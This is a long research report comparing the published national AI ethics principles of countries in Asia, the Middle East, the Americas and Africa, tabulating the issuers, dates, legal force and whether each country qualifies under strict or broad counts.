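The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a shared text, the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which its digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that develop or use AI commercially. The seven principles are:

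- Transparency and explainability.
- Fairness and equity.
- Security and safety.
- Robustness and reliability.
- Human-centricity.
- Privacy and data governance.
- Accountability and integrity.

The guide also helps organisations apply the principles. For instance, an organisation decides how closely people should supervise a system by estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. An online shop can usually recommend products without a person approving each result. When a hospital uses AI for diagnosis, a doctor should make the final decision because a mistake could be very serious. The ministers added a second guide, on generative AI, in January 2025.

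Endorsing the ASEAN guide, like endorsing the OECD principles, does not give a country its own set of principles. Five of ASEAN's eleven members have a text that may qualify. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia published theirs before the guide, so it cannot have prompted them. Singapore's Model Framework probably influenced the guide, because the guide's method for choosing the level of human supervision was already in the framework.

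Singapore focused mostly on practical advice. Its place in the strict count is open to doubt, mainly because two guiding statements at the start of a manual may not qualify as a list of principles.

Vietnam's nine principles have almost the same headings as those in Japan's 2017 draft. Vietnam is only a provisional entry in the broad count because its principles cover research and development, not every use of AI. Its parliament passed a binding AI law in December 2025, and principles in the law or in any ethics framework under it could strengthen the case for counting Vietnam.

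### Countries without a confirmed set

There is no confirmed national principle set for these 15 countries:

- **South-East Asia:** Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines and Timor-Leste.
- **East Asia:** Mongolia and North Korea.
- **South Asia:** Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

Brunei, Nepal, Pakistan and the Philippines are more likely than the others to have principles that qualify. Brunei's technology regulator consulted on its own AI ethics guide in 2024, and a final version could enter the strict count. Nepal and Pakistan approved national AI policies in 2025, and the Philippines has a national AI roadmap. Any of these documents could contain norms that would put the country in the broad count.

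## Which countries in the Middle East and Central Asia have published principles?

Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each have a free-standing set of AI principles. Türkiye, Israel and Kazakhstan probably belong in the broad count, but their entries are provisional until someone checks the official texts against the five-part test.

| Country | Text and issuer | Dates | Principles | Addressed to | Force and status in December 2026 | Count |
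|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, by the digital economy ministry | Approved 3 August 2022 | At least six, including humanity and society; inclusiveness and justice; privacy and data; transparency; responsibility and accountability | Several target groups, listed in the code | Soft law; no known replacement | Strict and broad |
| United Arab Emirates | *AI Ethics: Principles and Guidelines*, by the federal AI Office | December 2022; separate charter 2024 | Eight: fairness; accountability; transparency; explainability; robustness, safety and security; human-centred AI; sustainability; privacy | Public and private organisations that develop or operate AI | Soft law; relationship to the charter unclear | Strict and broad |
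| Saudi Arabia | *AI Ethics Principles*, by the Saudi Data and AI Authority | Draft August 2022, final text September 2023 | Seven: integrity and fairness; privacy and security; humanity; social and environmental benefits; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; accountability and responsibility | Public, private and non-profit organisations, and individuals | Soft law; current, with a wider policy in draft | Strict and broad |
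| Türkiye | National AI strategy for 2021–2025 | August 2021 | Several, including proportionality, fairness, privacy and transparency | Everyone involved in AI | Soft law; the strategy's period has ended | Broad, provisional |
| Israel | Policy on AI regulation and ethics, by the innovation and justice ministries | Draft 2022, final text December 2023 | A list modelled on the OECD's | Regulators and companies | Soft law | Broad, provisional |
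| Kazakhstan | Law on artificial intelligence | Signed November 2025, in force January 2026 | Several, including legality, fairness, transparency and accountability | State bodies, owners and users of AI systems | Binding | Broad, provisional |

The region therefore has three confirmed countries in both counts, and six in the broad count if the provisional entries hold.

### How Dubai came to stand for a country

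Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital government office, launched four AI principles in January 2019: ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. It had worked on them in 2018, which is probably why some lists give that year. Smart Dubai could not make policy for the UAE's other six emirates.

The Zurich survey, Anand and Deng, and Saheb nevertheless all treated Dubai's text as the UAE's. Tidjon and Khomh probably did too, because they count four principles for the UAE, which matches Dubai's four headings, and their data are seven months older than the earliest known federal text.

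The UAE federal government's *AI Ethics: Principles & Guidelines* is dated December 2022. It covers the public and private sectors and meets all five conditions. Unless an older federal document exists, surveys that date the UAE's national principles to 2019 are wrong.

The federal drafters seem to have reused Dubai's work. A footnote to their definitions cites a dictionary page viewed on 4 October 2018, when Smart Dubai was preparing its own text. The first four federal principles (fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability) are also the four parts of Dubai's "ethics" heading. The surveys were wrong about who had issued the principles, but much of the content was later adopted nationally.

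### The UAE's federal principles and the 2024 charter

The federal principles apply only to AI systems that make or inform "significant decisions". A decision can be significant because of its effect on one person, as when a company uses AI to decide whom to make redundant. Decisions that hardly matter individually can also be significant at scale. For example, bias in what a website shows millions of visitors could affect a whole group.

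For significant decisions, the organisation operating the system should give people a way to challenge the result. "Critical" decisions, such as a verdict that could lead to a life sentence, should also have an external audit. The guidelines are voluntary, and the AI Office disclaims responsibility for any misuse of them. Whoever uses them is responsible for the consequences.

In 2024 the UAE added a charter with 12 principles. KPMG's *The Future of AI Governance* names them:

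1. Strengthening human-machine ties
2. Safety
3. Algorithmic bias
4. Data privacy
5. Transparency
6. Human oversight
7. Governance and accountability
8. Technological excellence
9. Human commitment
10. Peaceful coexistence with AI
11. Promoting AI awareness for an inclusive future
12. Commitment to treaties and applicable laws

Some of these, such as technological excellence, look more like goals than ethical norms. The charter has no heading for sustainability, one of the eight principles from 2022, and it is unclear whether the charter replaces the earlier set or supplements it. A researcher looking for "the UAE's AI principles" could therefore report four, eight or twelve, depending on which document they find first.

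### Jordan's code came before the UAE's

Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship (MoDEE) published *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2022) in Arabic and English. The code was approved on 3 August 2022, according to the official file's name. This was two weeks before Saudi Arabia released its draft for comment and four months before the UAE's federal principles.

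Jordan is easy to overlook because its code appeared too late for Tidjon and Khomh's ranking. Surveys from before August 2022 would list the UAE as having principles and Jordan as having none, although neither country had a national set at the time.

### Saudi Arabia: mandatory wording, voluntary reporting

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, the government body in charge of data and AI policy, has given different accounts of when its principles appeared. The 2022 text was a draft, and the authority announced a public consultation on it on 17 August of that year, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2022). But the authority's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah in September 2026 that work began in 2021 and that the kingdom issued the document in 2022.

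September 2023 is the safer adoption date for Saudi Arabia's principles, because the Arabic edition of the *AI Ethics Principles* (2023) carries that date and is labelled "first version". This puts Saudi Arabia after both Jordan and the UAE. English-language commentaries call the later text "AI Ethics Principles 2.0", which suggests that a finished version came before it.

The authority made two important changes after the consultation. The 2022 draft would have let developers build systems that broke the rules if they could show that the purpose was to protect public health, people's lives or the vital interests of the kingdom. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* reports that the final text drops this exception. It also adds four levels of risk, which closely resemble those of the EU's AI Act:

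- **Little or no risk**, such as spam filters: no restrictions, though the authority recommends following the principles.
- **Limited risk:** the principles apply.
- **High risk to fundamental rights:** the system also needs conformity assessments and has to meet any relevant legal requirements.
- **Unacceptable risk**, such as social scoring or the exploitation of children: not allowed.

#### What an organisation has to do

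The principles apply to all public, private and non-profit organisations and individuals that develop or adopt AI. Each principle comes with steps for four stages of a system's life: planning and design, data preparation, building and measuring, and deployment and monitoring.

Under the fairness principle, a bank planning a model to assess loan applications, for example, should choose a measure of fairness and decide what result would count as unfair. When it prepares the data, it should leave out sensitive information such as ethnic origin or religion, or justify keeping it. After launch, it should keep checking the results for different groups and consider changing the model if they drift beyond the limit it set. Because the bank chooses both the measure and the limit, two banks could treat applicants quite differently and both comply.

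The authority also expects organisations to make named people responsible for AI ethics. The head of the organisation or of its data office approves an ethics plan and an annual report, and passes unresolved problems to the authority. A compliance officer, an AI officer and a system assessor share the remaining work, which includes training staff and auditing systems.

Reporting to the government is voluntary. An organisation can register with the authority, which measures its progress against a checklist, the results of internal or external assessments, and the organisation's own targets. Those that do well receive "incentive tags". Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia* lists five tags, from "conscious" to "pioneer", which are valid for a year and accompany an accreditation certificate. The authority awarded certificates to 40 organisations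 at a meeting in Riyadh, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates*. Because taking part is voluntary, these organisations are likely to be ones that already took AI ethics seriously.

#### Are the Saudi principles binding?

LegalCommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* points out that the principles seem mandatory in some passages and optional in others. The definitions describe organisations that "must" comply, and the ban on unacceptable systems is worded like a law. Yet the chapter on compliance covers only optional registration and incentive tags.

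A cabinet resolution from December 2019 gives the authority a legal mandate to set AI policies and standards and monitor whether government and other bodies follow them. But Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms. A regulator would have to rely on another law, such as the one on personal data, to punish a company for running a social scoring system. The principles are therefore best classed as soft law.

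#### What has changed since 2023

Saudi Arabia's seven principles are still current. Al-Eqtisadiah listed them in its report on UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics, which opened in Riyadh on 14 September 2026. The country has meanwhile been working on more detailed rules.

On 3 April 2026 the authority opened a month-long consultation on a Responsible AI Policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to almost the same groups as the principles. It would require developers to design systems for privacy, transparency and safety, and organisations to set up internal governance structures. There is no sign yet that the government has adopted the policy. If it does, some of the principles' recommendations could become compulsory.

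The other new text is the National AI Risk Management Framework, a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) covered its launch on 14 July. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) presented it as new on 29 September, so dating the framework from that article would place it eleven weeks too late. The framework is a reference guide for government and private bodies. The news site Akhbaar24 reports it has seven core principles of its own, which are easy to confuse with the seven ethics principles. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* traces it to the same 2019 resolution.

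### Kazakhstan: principles in a statute

Most governments in the region published principles before passing any legislation. Kazakhstan put its principles directly into its AI law, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed in November 2025. An early article lists the principles, and later articles contain specific duties and bans. For instance, the law lists transparency as a general principle and separately requires labels on AI-generated content.

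Someone who sees an unlabelled synthetic video can point to a definite breach of the labelling rule, but it would be much harder to show that the publisher had violated "transparency" in general. The principles are mainly useful for interpreting the specific rules and guiding officials who write new ones.

The Kyrgyz Republic has taken a similar approach with its Digital Code of 2025, which includes a chapter on AI systems. It may qualify for the broad count if that chapter states principles specifically for AI, not only for digital technology in general.

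### Have regional texts led to national ones?

The Digital Cooperation Organization, based in Riyadh, has seven principles:

1. Accountability
2. Transparency and explainability
3. Fairness and non-discrimination
4. Privacy
5. Sustainability and environmental impact
6. Human-centred development and social benefit
7. Human autonomy and oversight

The organisation's secretariat wrote them, building on a declaration from a Riyadh summit in September 2022. Under the transparency principle, for example, organisations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, offer them a human instead.

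The DCO's disclaimer describes the document as general information, so a country's membership in the DCO does not mean it has adopted the document. The secretariat also drew on frameworks that members already had. Jordan and Saudi Arabia had published their principles by 2023, before the DCO's text appeared in 2025.

The DCO is also not strictly regional, since its members include Greece, Rwanda and Bangladesh but not the UAE. In a separate study of 16 member states, the DCO found clear AI roadmaps in Bahrain, Jordan, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, while Kuwait had no formal national strategy yet. Those roadmaps would count only if they contain ethical principles.

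The Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab monarchies, has a guide to AI ethics. Bahrain is the member to check first because it announced in 2025 that it would use the guide alongside a national AI policy. Bahrain would count as having published national principles if its government formally adopted the guide's principles as its own.

Two other texts are even harder to count as national. The Arab League's organisation for education, culture and science published the ALECSO charter on AI ethics (2025), which covers AI in those three fields. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics* mentions a Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. Neither charter binds a government or shows that one has adopted principles for its own country.

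### Countries whose position is still open

It is not yet known whether these 17 countries and territories have a national principle set:

- **The Gulf:** Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar.
- **Elsewhere in the Middle East:** Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria and Yemen.
- **The Caucasus:** Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia.
- **Central Asia:** the Kyrgyz Republic, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

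Countries without an entry should not be counted as having no principles. Arabic sources support the entries for Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but there has been no systematic Arabic search for the other Arab countries and no search in Turkish, Russian, Persian or Hebrew. Besides Bahrain and the Kyrgyz Republic, the best candidates for having published principles are Qatar and Oman, where ministries have worked on guidance for the ethical use of AI. Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan have national AI strategies that might contain ethical norms.

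*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point because researchers around the world collected the evidence in their own languages. The index covers 135 countries and has a partner for the Middle East and North Africa at the American University in Cairo. However, its data end on 30 September 2025, too early to include Kazakhstan's law. It also records some commitment to responsible AI by 126 of the 135 governments, but this is a much looser standard than having a named list of principles, so each country's documents would still need checking.

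## Which countries in the Americas have published principles?

No country in the Americas has a confirmed free-standing set of AI principles. The United States belongs in the broad count because of a 2020 memorandum on regulation that is still in effect after two changes of president. Canada and six Latin American countries have texts that probably qualify, but their entries are provisional until someone checks the official documents against the five-part test.

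| Country | Text and issuer | Dates | Principles | Addressed to | Force and status in December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by the Office of Management and Budget | Draft 7 January 2020, final text 17 November 2020 | Ten, including public participation; flexibility; fairness and non-discrimination; transparency; safety and security | Federal agencies that regulate private companies | Soft law; still an official reference in April 2025 | Broad |
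| Canada | Voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, by the innovation ministry | September 2023 | Six: accountability; safety; fairness and equity; transparency; human oversight and monitoring; validity and robustness | Companies that develop or manage such systems | Soft law; no known replacement | Strict and broad, provisional |
| Mexico | *Principles and Guidance for Impact Analyses*, by the federal government | 2018 | Names unconfirmed | Federal administration | Soft law; present standing unclear | Neither |
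| Brazil | National AI strategy, by the science ministry | April 2021 | Five, taken from the OECD | Government, companies and researchers | Soft law | Broad, provisional |
| Chile | National AI policy, by the science ministry | October 2021, updated 2024 | Four, on well-being, rights and safety; sustainable development; inclusion; international engagement | The whole country | Soft law | Broad, provisional |
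| Colombia | Ethical framework for AI, by the national government | Draft 2020, final text 2021; new AI policy February 2025 | Several, including human control, non-discrimination and the rights of children | Mainly public bodies | Soft law | Broad, provisional; strict if the framework covers private bodies |
| Uruguay | AI strategies, by the digital government agency | 2019 for the public sector, 2024 for the country | Several, including transparency and privacy by design | Public bodies at first, later everyone | Soft law | Broad from 2024, provisional |
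| Peru | AI law and the decree that implements it | Law July 2023, decree September 2025 | Several, including privacy and ethical development | Public and private bodies | Binding; duties start in stages | Broad, provisional |
| Costa Rica | National AI strategy, by the science ministry | October 2024 | Several; names unconfirmed | The whole country | Soft law | Broad, provisional |
| Argentina | Recommendations for trustworthy AI, by the undersecretariat for information technologies | June 2023 | Several, drawing on UNESCO's | Mainly public bodies | Soft law; present standing unclear | Neither |
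| Dominican Republic | National AI strategy | October 2023 | Unconfirmed | The whole country | Soft law | Open |
| Cuba | National AI strategy | 2024 | Unconfirmed | The whole country | Soft law | Open |
| Jamaica | Recommendations of a national task force | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Government | Advice, with no confirmed adoption | Neither |

If every provisional entry were confirmed, the Americas would have eight countries in the broad count and two (Canada and Colombia) in the strict one. The broad count would rise to ten if the Dominican Republic's and Cuba's strategies both contain norms as well as goals.

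### The United States: lists that change with the president

Since 2020, the US government has issued at least seven lists of AI principles. Presidents have dropped some of their predecessors' lists and left others in place.

| Date | Text | Principles | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February and July 2020 | Defence and intelligence principles | Two separate lists | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Intelligence list still an official reference in 2025 |
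| 17 November 2020 | *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* | Ten | Regulation of private-sector AI | Still an official reference in 2025 |
| 3 December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Nine | Civilian agencies' own use of AI | In force |
| October 2022 | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | Five | Automated systems that affect the public | Abandoned |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Eight | Federal AI policy | Revoked in January 2025 |
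| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319 | Two | Language models that agencies buy | In force |

#### The two civilian lists of 2020

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, released a draft of its ten regulatory principles in January 2020. Finadium, a financial research firm, described reducing regulatory burden as a major theme of the draft. OMB issued the final memorandum that November. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Government’s Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020), agencies should consider the principles when deciding whether private-sector AI needs regulation.

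For instance, a regulator considering a rule on AI in lending would take into account fairness to borrowers and whether the rule would hold back innovation. The bank itself would have no new duty. The British principles of 2023 work in much the same way, and the broad count includes them because they cover every sector. For consistency, it includes the United States too.

The better-known list is in The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), the order that President Trump signed 16 days later. Federal AI should be:

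- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

Agencies have to list their uses of AI every year and fix or retire any system that doesn't follow the principles. If nobody could explain how a system for sorting benefit claims reached its results, for example, the agency would have to fix or withdraw it. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a person whose claim the system had rejected could not sue under it.

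Order 13960 covers only civilian agencies' own AI, so it fails the second condition. Someone surveying national principles could still easily mistake it for the US set. In August 2022, according to *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD*, it was the only US entry among initiatives with "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in their titles. The title of the ten regulatory principles contains none of these words, so a keyword search would find Order 13960 and miss the ten principles, which do meet the conditions.

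#### Biden's Blueprint

In October 2022 the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Its five principles were safe and effective systems; protection against algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. The last principle was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a human who can correct mistakes.

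The Blueprint is the closest the United States has come to a free-standing national set of principles. A 2023 survey could have included the country in the strict count, but that was debatable even then because a disclaimer in the Blueprint described it as non-binding and not a statement of government policy.

President Biden's order of October 2023 had more force. It set out eight guiding principles and priorities, including safety, privacy and support for workers. It also required AI companies to share the results of safety tests with the government, though the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) notes that the order relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

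#### What Trump reversed in 2025 and what stayed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, another order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, as quoted in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. That policy sets a goal for the country rather than norms for people who build or use AI. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed, although no order revoked it by name. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still presents the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement.

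The rules for agencies changed less than this suggests. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB's memoranda as a bridge between the principles in executive orders and agencies' daily work. In April 2025, OMB's director issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which replaced Biden's main memorandum but called the new requirements consistent with Order 13960. It requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they cannot reduce its risks properly. It also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 order had left out.

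One of Vought's footnotes refers agencies to the ten principles of November 2020 for guidance on AI outside the federal government. Vought had issued the draft of those principles as acting director, which may help explain why they survived. Later evidence suggests that Order 13960 also survived. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites it, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists it among the orders that place AI requirements on agencies.

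In July 2025 Trump added two "Unbiased AI Principles" in The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). They apply to large language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model should be truthful, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** it should not favour "ideological dogmas", of which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

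The Blueprint and the 2025 order define bias very differently. The Blueprint addressed the risk that automated systems would treat people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. The 2025 order is mainly about political slant in a model's answers, and it classes some attempts to correct for unequal treatment as a source of bias.

The two principles carry a sanction, which is rare for such lists. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. OMB set out the details in December 2025. According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the requirements to their contracts and procurement policies. Suppliers must at least provide documents about the model and its acceptable use, resources for users and a way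 to give feedback. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that suppliers may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

#### Is there a federal statement for the whole country in December 2026?

The ten principles from 2020 are the only known federal list that still applies to AI across the private sector. The latest sign of official support for them is from April 2025, so newer evidence of support is needed to cite them as current policy.

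Two more recent frameworks are candidates. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, lists a National Policy Framework for AI dated 20 March 2026, which still needs to be checked for named principles. The other is a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish it. As long as this second framework is confidential, it fails the fifth condition, whatever it contains.

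New US texts may also become harder to find. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. But a survey that searches only for "artificial intelligence" could miss federal documents published after that date.

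### Why the White House Accord is not a national set

On the same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones:

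1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The president signed and published the Accord, so it arguably meets the first condition. It fails the second because it concerns only a handful of frontier AI companies, and not, for example, hospitals that buy diagnostic systems or employers that screen applicants.

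It also fails the fourth condition, because the layers are procedures for checking on a company, not ethical principles. The auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A system could pass such an audit and still treat people unfairly if its designers never required fairness. The clearest norm in the text is that models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

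The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was "almost like a constitution" and morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Such a law would count in this section only if it stated named principles.

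Biden had used the same method. By September 2023, 15 companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing before release and labelling AI-generated content, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Those commitments are not a national set of principles either.

### Canada: six principles that outlived their bill

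Canada funded AI research early but took longer to publish principles for the whole country. Its 2017 national strategy gave 125 million dollars to a research institute, mostly to train and attract researchers. The government's 2019 directive on automated decision-making binds only federal departments, and the Montréal Declaration came from a university.

Canada's government attached six principles to its proposed AI law, but they never became binding because the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The innovation ministry had already used the same six headings in its voluntary code of September 2023. A company that signs the code agrees, for example, to assess a model's training data for bias.

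Canada's code is voluntary for companies, like the White House Accord. It is a stronger candidate for a set of national principles because a ministry wrote it, any company in the field can sign it, and it names principles such as fairness and transparency. It may still not qualify, because it covers only advanced generative AI and its commitments apply only to companies that sign.

### Who published first in Latin America?

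Mexico was the first country in the Americas to publish AI principles, if lists for public administration count. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) reports that the Mexican government published principles and a guide to impact analysis in 2018 for AI in the federal administration. Tidjon and Khomh's country table omits Mexico, although the country had official AI principles before 2022. The principles do not apply to the private sector, so Mexico is in neither count.

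Uruguay's 2019 strategy has the same limitation. Its title limits it to digital government, so it does not apply to private companies such as banks. Uruguay published its first strategy for the whole country in 2024.

Colombia adopted a national policy on digital transformation and AI in November 2019. Its AI "principles" are mainly policy directions, such as building infrastructure and creating a market for AI. Colombia addressed ethics in a separate framework, which mainly advises public bodies. The government released a draft for comment in 2020 and completed the framework in 2021. By August 2022 Colombia had also told the OECD about a dashboard for tracking how the principles were being put into practice.

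The next countries to publish were Brazil, which released its strategy in April 2021, and Chile, which released its policy that October. As of March 2021, both had only committed to writing a strategy, according to Bradley and colleagues.

The three countries that surveys usually compare therefore published in the order Uruguay, Colombia, Chile. If only ethical principles for the whole country count, Brazil was probably first, about six months ahead of Chile. Colombia's final framework also appeared after Brazil's strategy, so a ranking that puts Colombia first, as Tidjon and Khomh's does, must use the 2020 draft or the 2019 policy directions.

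### Peru: from a short law to a binding decree

Peru's AI law of July 2023 declares the promotion of AI to be in the national interest and lists principles such as privacy, ethical development and risk-based security standards. The law is brief and does not detail what companies must do to follow these principles.

Peru's government added detailed rules in September 2025 through a supreme decree, a binding regulation issued by the executive. The decree bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, including systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must tell customers and ensure that a human can intervene. The duties start at different times for different sectors, so some organisations will have several years to prepare.

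In a foreword to the Global Index on Responsible AI by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, calls Peru's law one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. He is judging the law's text, and the index's data end only weeks after the decree, so they cannot show whether anyone has followed or enforced it. Peru's date in the broad count is 2023 because the law already contained principles.

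### Argentina, Central America and the Caribbean

Argentina's recommendations of June 2023 are mainly for people who run AI projects in the public sector, so they do not meet the second condition. Bradley and colleagues also report an earlier national strategy that emphasised human rights. That strategy could qualify Argentina for the broad count if it states named norms and no later government abandoned it.

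In Central America, Costa Rica's strategy is the most likely to count as published principles. In the Caribbean, the Dominican Republic and Cuba have national strategies, while Jamaica's task force had only advised the government on what a policy should contain.

There are more regional texts than national ones. Governments from Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in October 2023 and another in Montevideo a year later, together with a joint work plan. Researchers had issued a different Montevideo Declaration on AI in March 2023, and the two are easy to confuse. None of these declarations is a national set of principles.

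UNESCO's office for the Caribbean started an initiative in 2020 to develop a regional strategy on the ethical use of AI, which led to a policy roadmap. At the time, Bradley and colleagues found no Caribbean government that had adopted a national strategy or promised to write one, so the roadmap was a proposal to governments.

### Countries without a confirmed set

There is no confirmed national principle set for these 22 countries:

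- **Central America:** Belize, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama.
- **South America:** Bolivia, Ecuador, Guyana, Paraguay, Suriname and Venezuela.
- **Caribbean:** Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Dominica, Grenada, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago.

None of these countries had a national AI strategy in March 2021, according to Bradley and colleagues. No one has systematically searched their governments' websites since then, so some of them may have published principles. El Salvador is the country to check first, because it passed a law in 2025 to promote AI.

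## Which African countries have published principles?

Egypt and Mauritius each have a standalone set of AI principles, and they are the only African countries confirmed in either count. South Africa published a draft AI policy in April 2026 but withdrew it because its reference list contained invented sources. Eleven other African countries have a final or draft national AI strategy or policy that may contain principles.

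| Country | Text and issuer | Dates | Principles | Addressed to | Force and status in December 2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI*, by the National Council for AI | Adopted 19 April 2023; separate national guidelines 14 March 2026 | Five: human-centredness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability; security and safety | Everyone involved in AI, with extra rules for developers and government projects | Soft law; no known replacement, with an AI law in final drafting | Strict and broad |
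| Mauritius | *FAIR Guidelines for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by the information technology ministry | Dated 2025, launched 9 April 2026 | Four: fairness; accountability; inclusiveness and integrity; responsibility | Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society | Soft law; current | Strict and broad |
| Rwanda | National AI policy, approved by the cabinet | April 2023 | Unconfirmed | The whole country | Soft law | Open |
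| Kenya | National AI strategy, by the digital economy ministry | 2025 | Unconfirmed; a separate bill lists five | The whole country | Soft law | Open |
| Nigeria | National AI strategy | By July 2025 | Unconfirmed; a separate bill lists several | The whole country | Soft law | Open |
| Algeria, Benin, Ethiopia, Ghana, Lesotho, Senegal, Tunisia and Zambia | National strategies, policies or drafts | By July 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Soft law or draft | Open |
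| South Africa | Draft national AI policy, by the communications department | Published 10 April 2026, withdrawn 12 June 2026 | None adopted | The whole country | Withdrawn; redraft planned | Neither |

The open entries come mainly from Okolo and Raji (2026). *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* lists 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy as of July 2025, including Egypt and Mauritius. If the other 11 had all adopted texts that state norms, Africa's broad count would rise from two to 13, but that is unlikely because some of the texts were only drafts.

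### Which African government was first?

Egypt is the earliest of the African countries confirmed under the strict count. Its National Council for AI adopted a charter for responsible AI on 19 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*. Among Arab governments, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had already published their principles.

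Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in the same month, and one of the policy's priorities is practical guidance on AI ethics. If a Rwandan authority had formally issued that guidance as a separate document before 19 April, Rwanda would be first instead of Egypt.

In 2021 Egypt became the first Arab and African country to adhere to the OECD Recommendation. This is easy to confuse with the publication of Egypt's own principles, which came later.

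Under the broad count, it is unclear which African country published first. Mauritius published an AI strategy in November 2018. Bradley and colleagues found that in March 2021 it was still the only African country with a comprehensive strategy, and noted that the strategy made minimal reference to human rights. The Commonwealth's summary mentions a proposal for a permanent ethics committee and a working group to amend the data protection law. These are plans for dealing with ethical questions later, so the strategy probably doesn't meet the fourth condition. If a full reading found named norms, Mauritius would be more than four years ahead of Egypt's charter.

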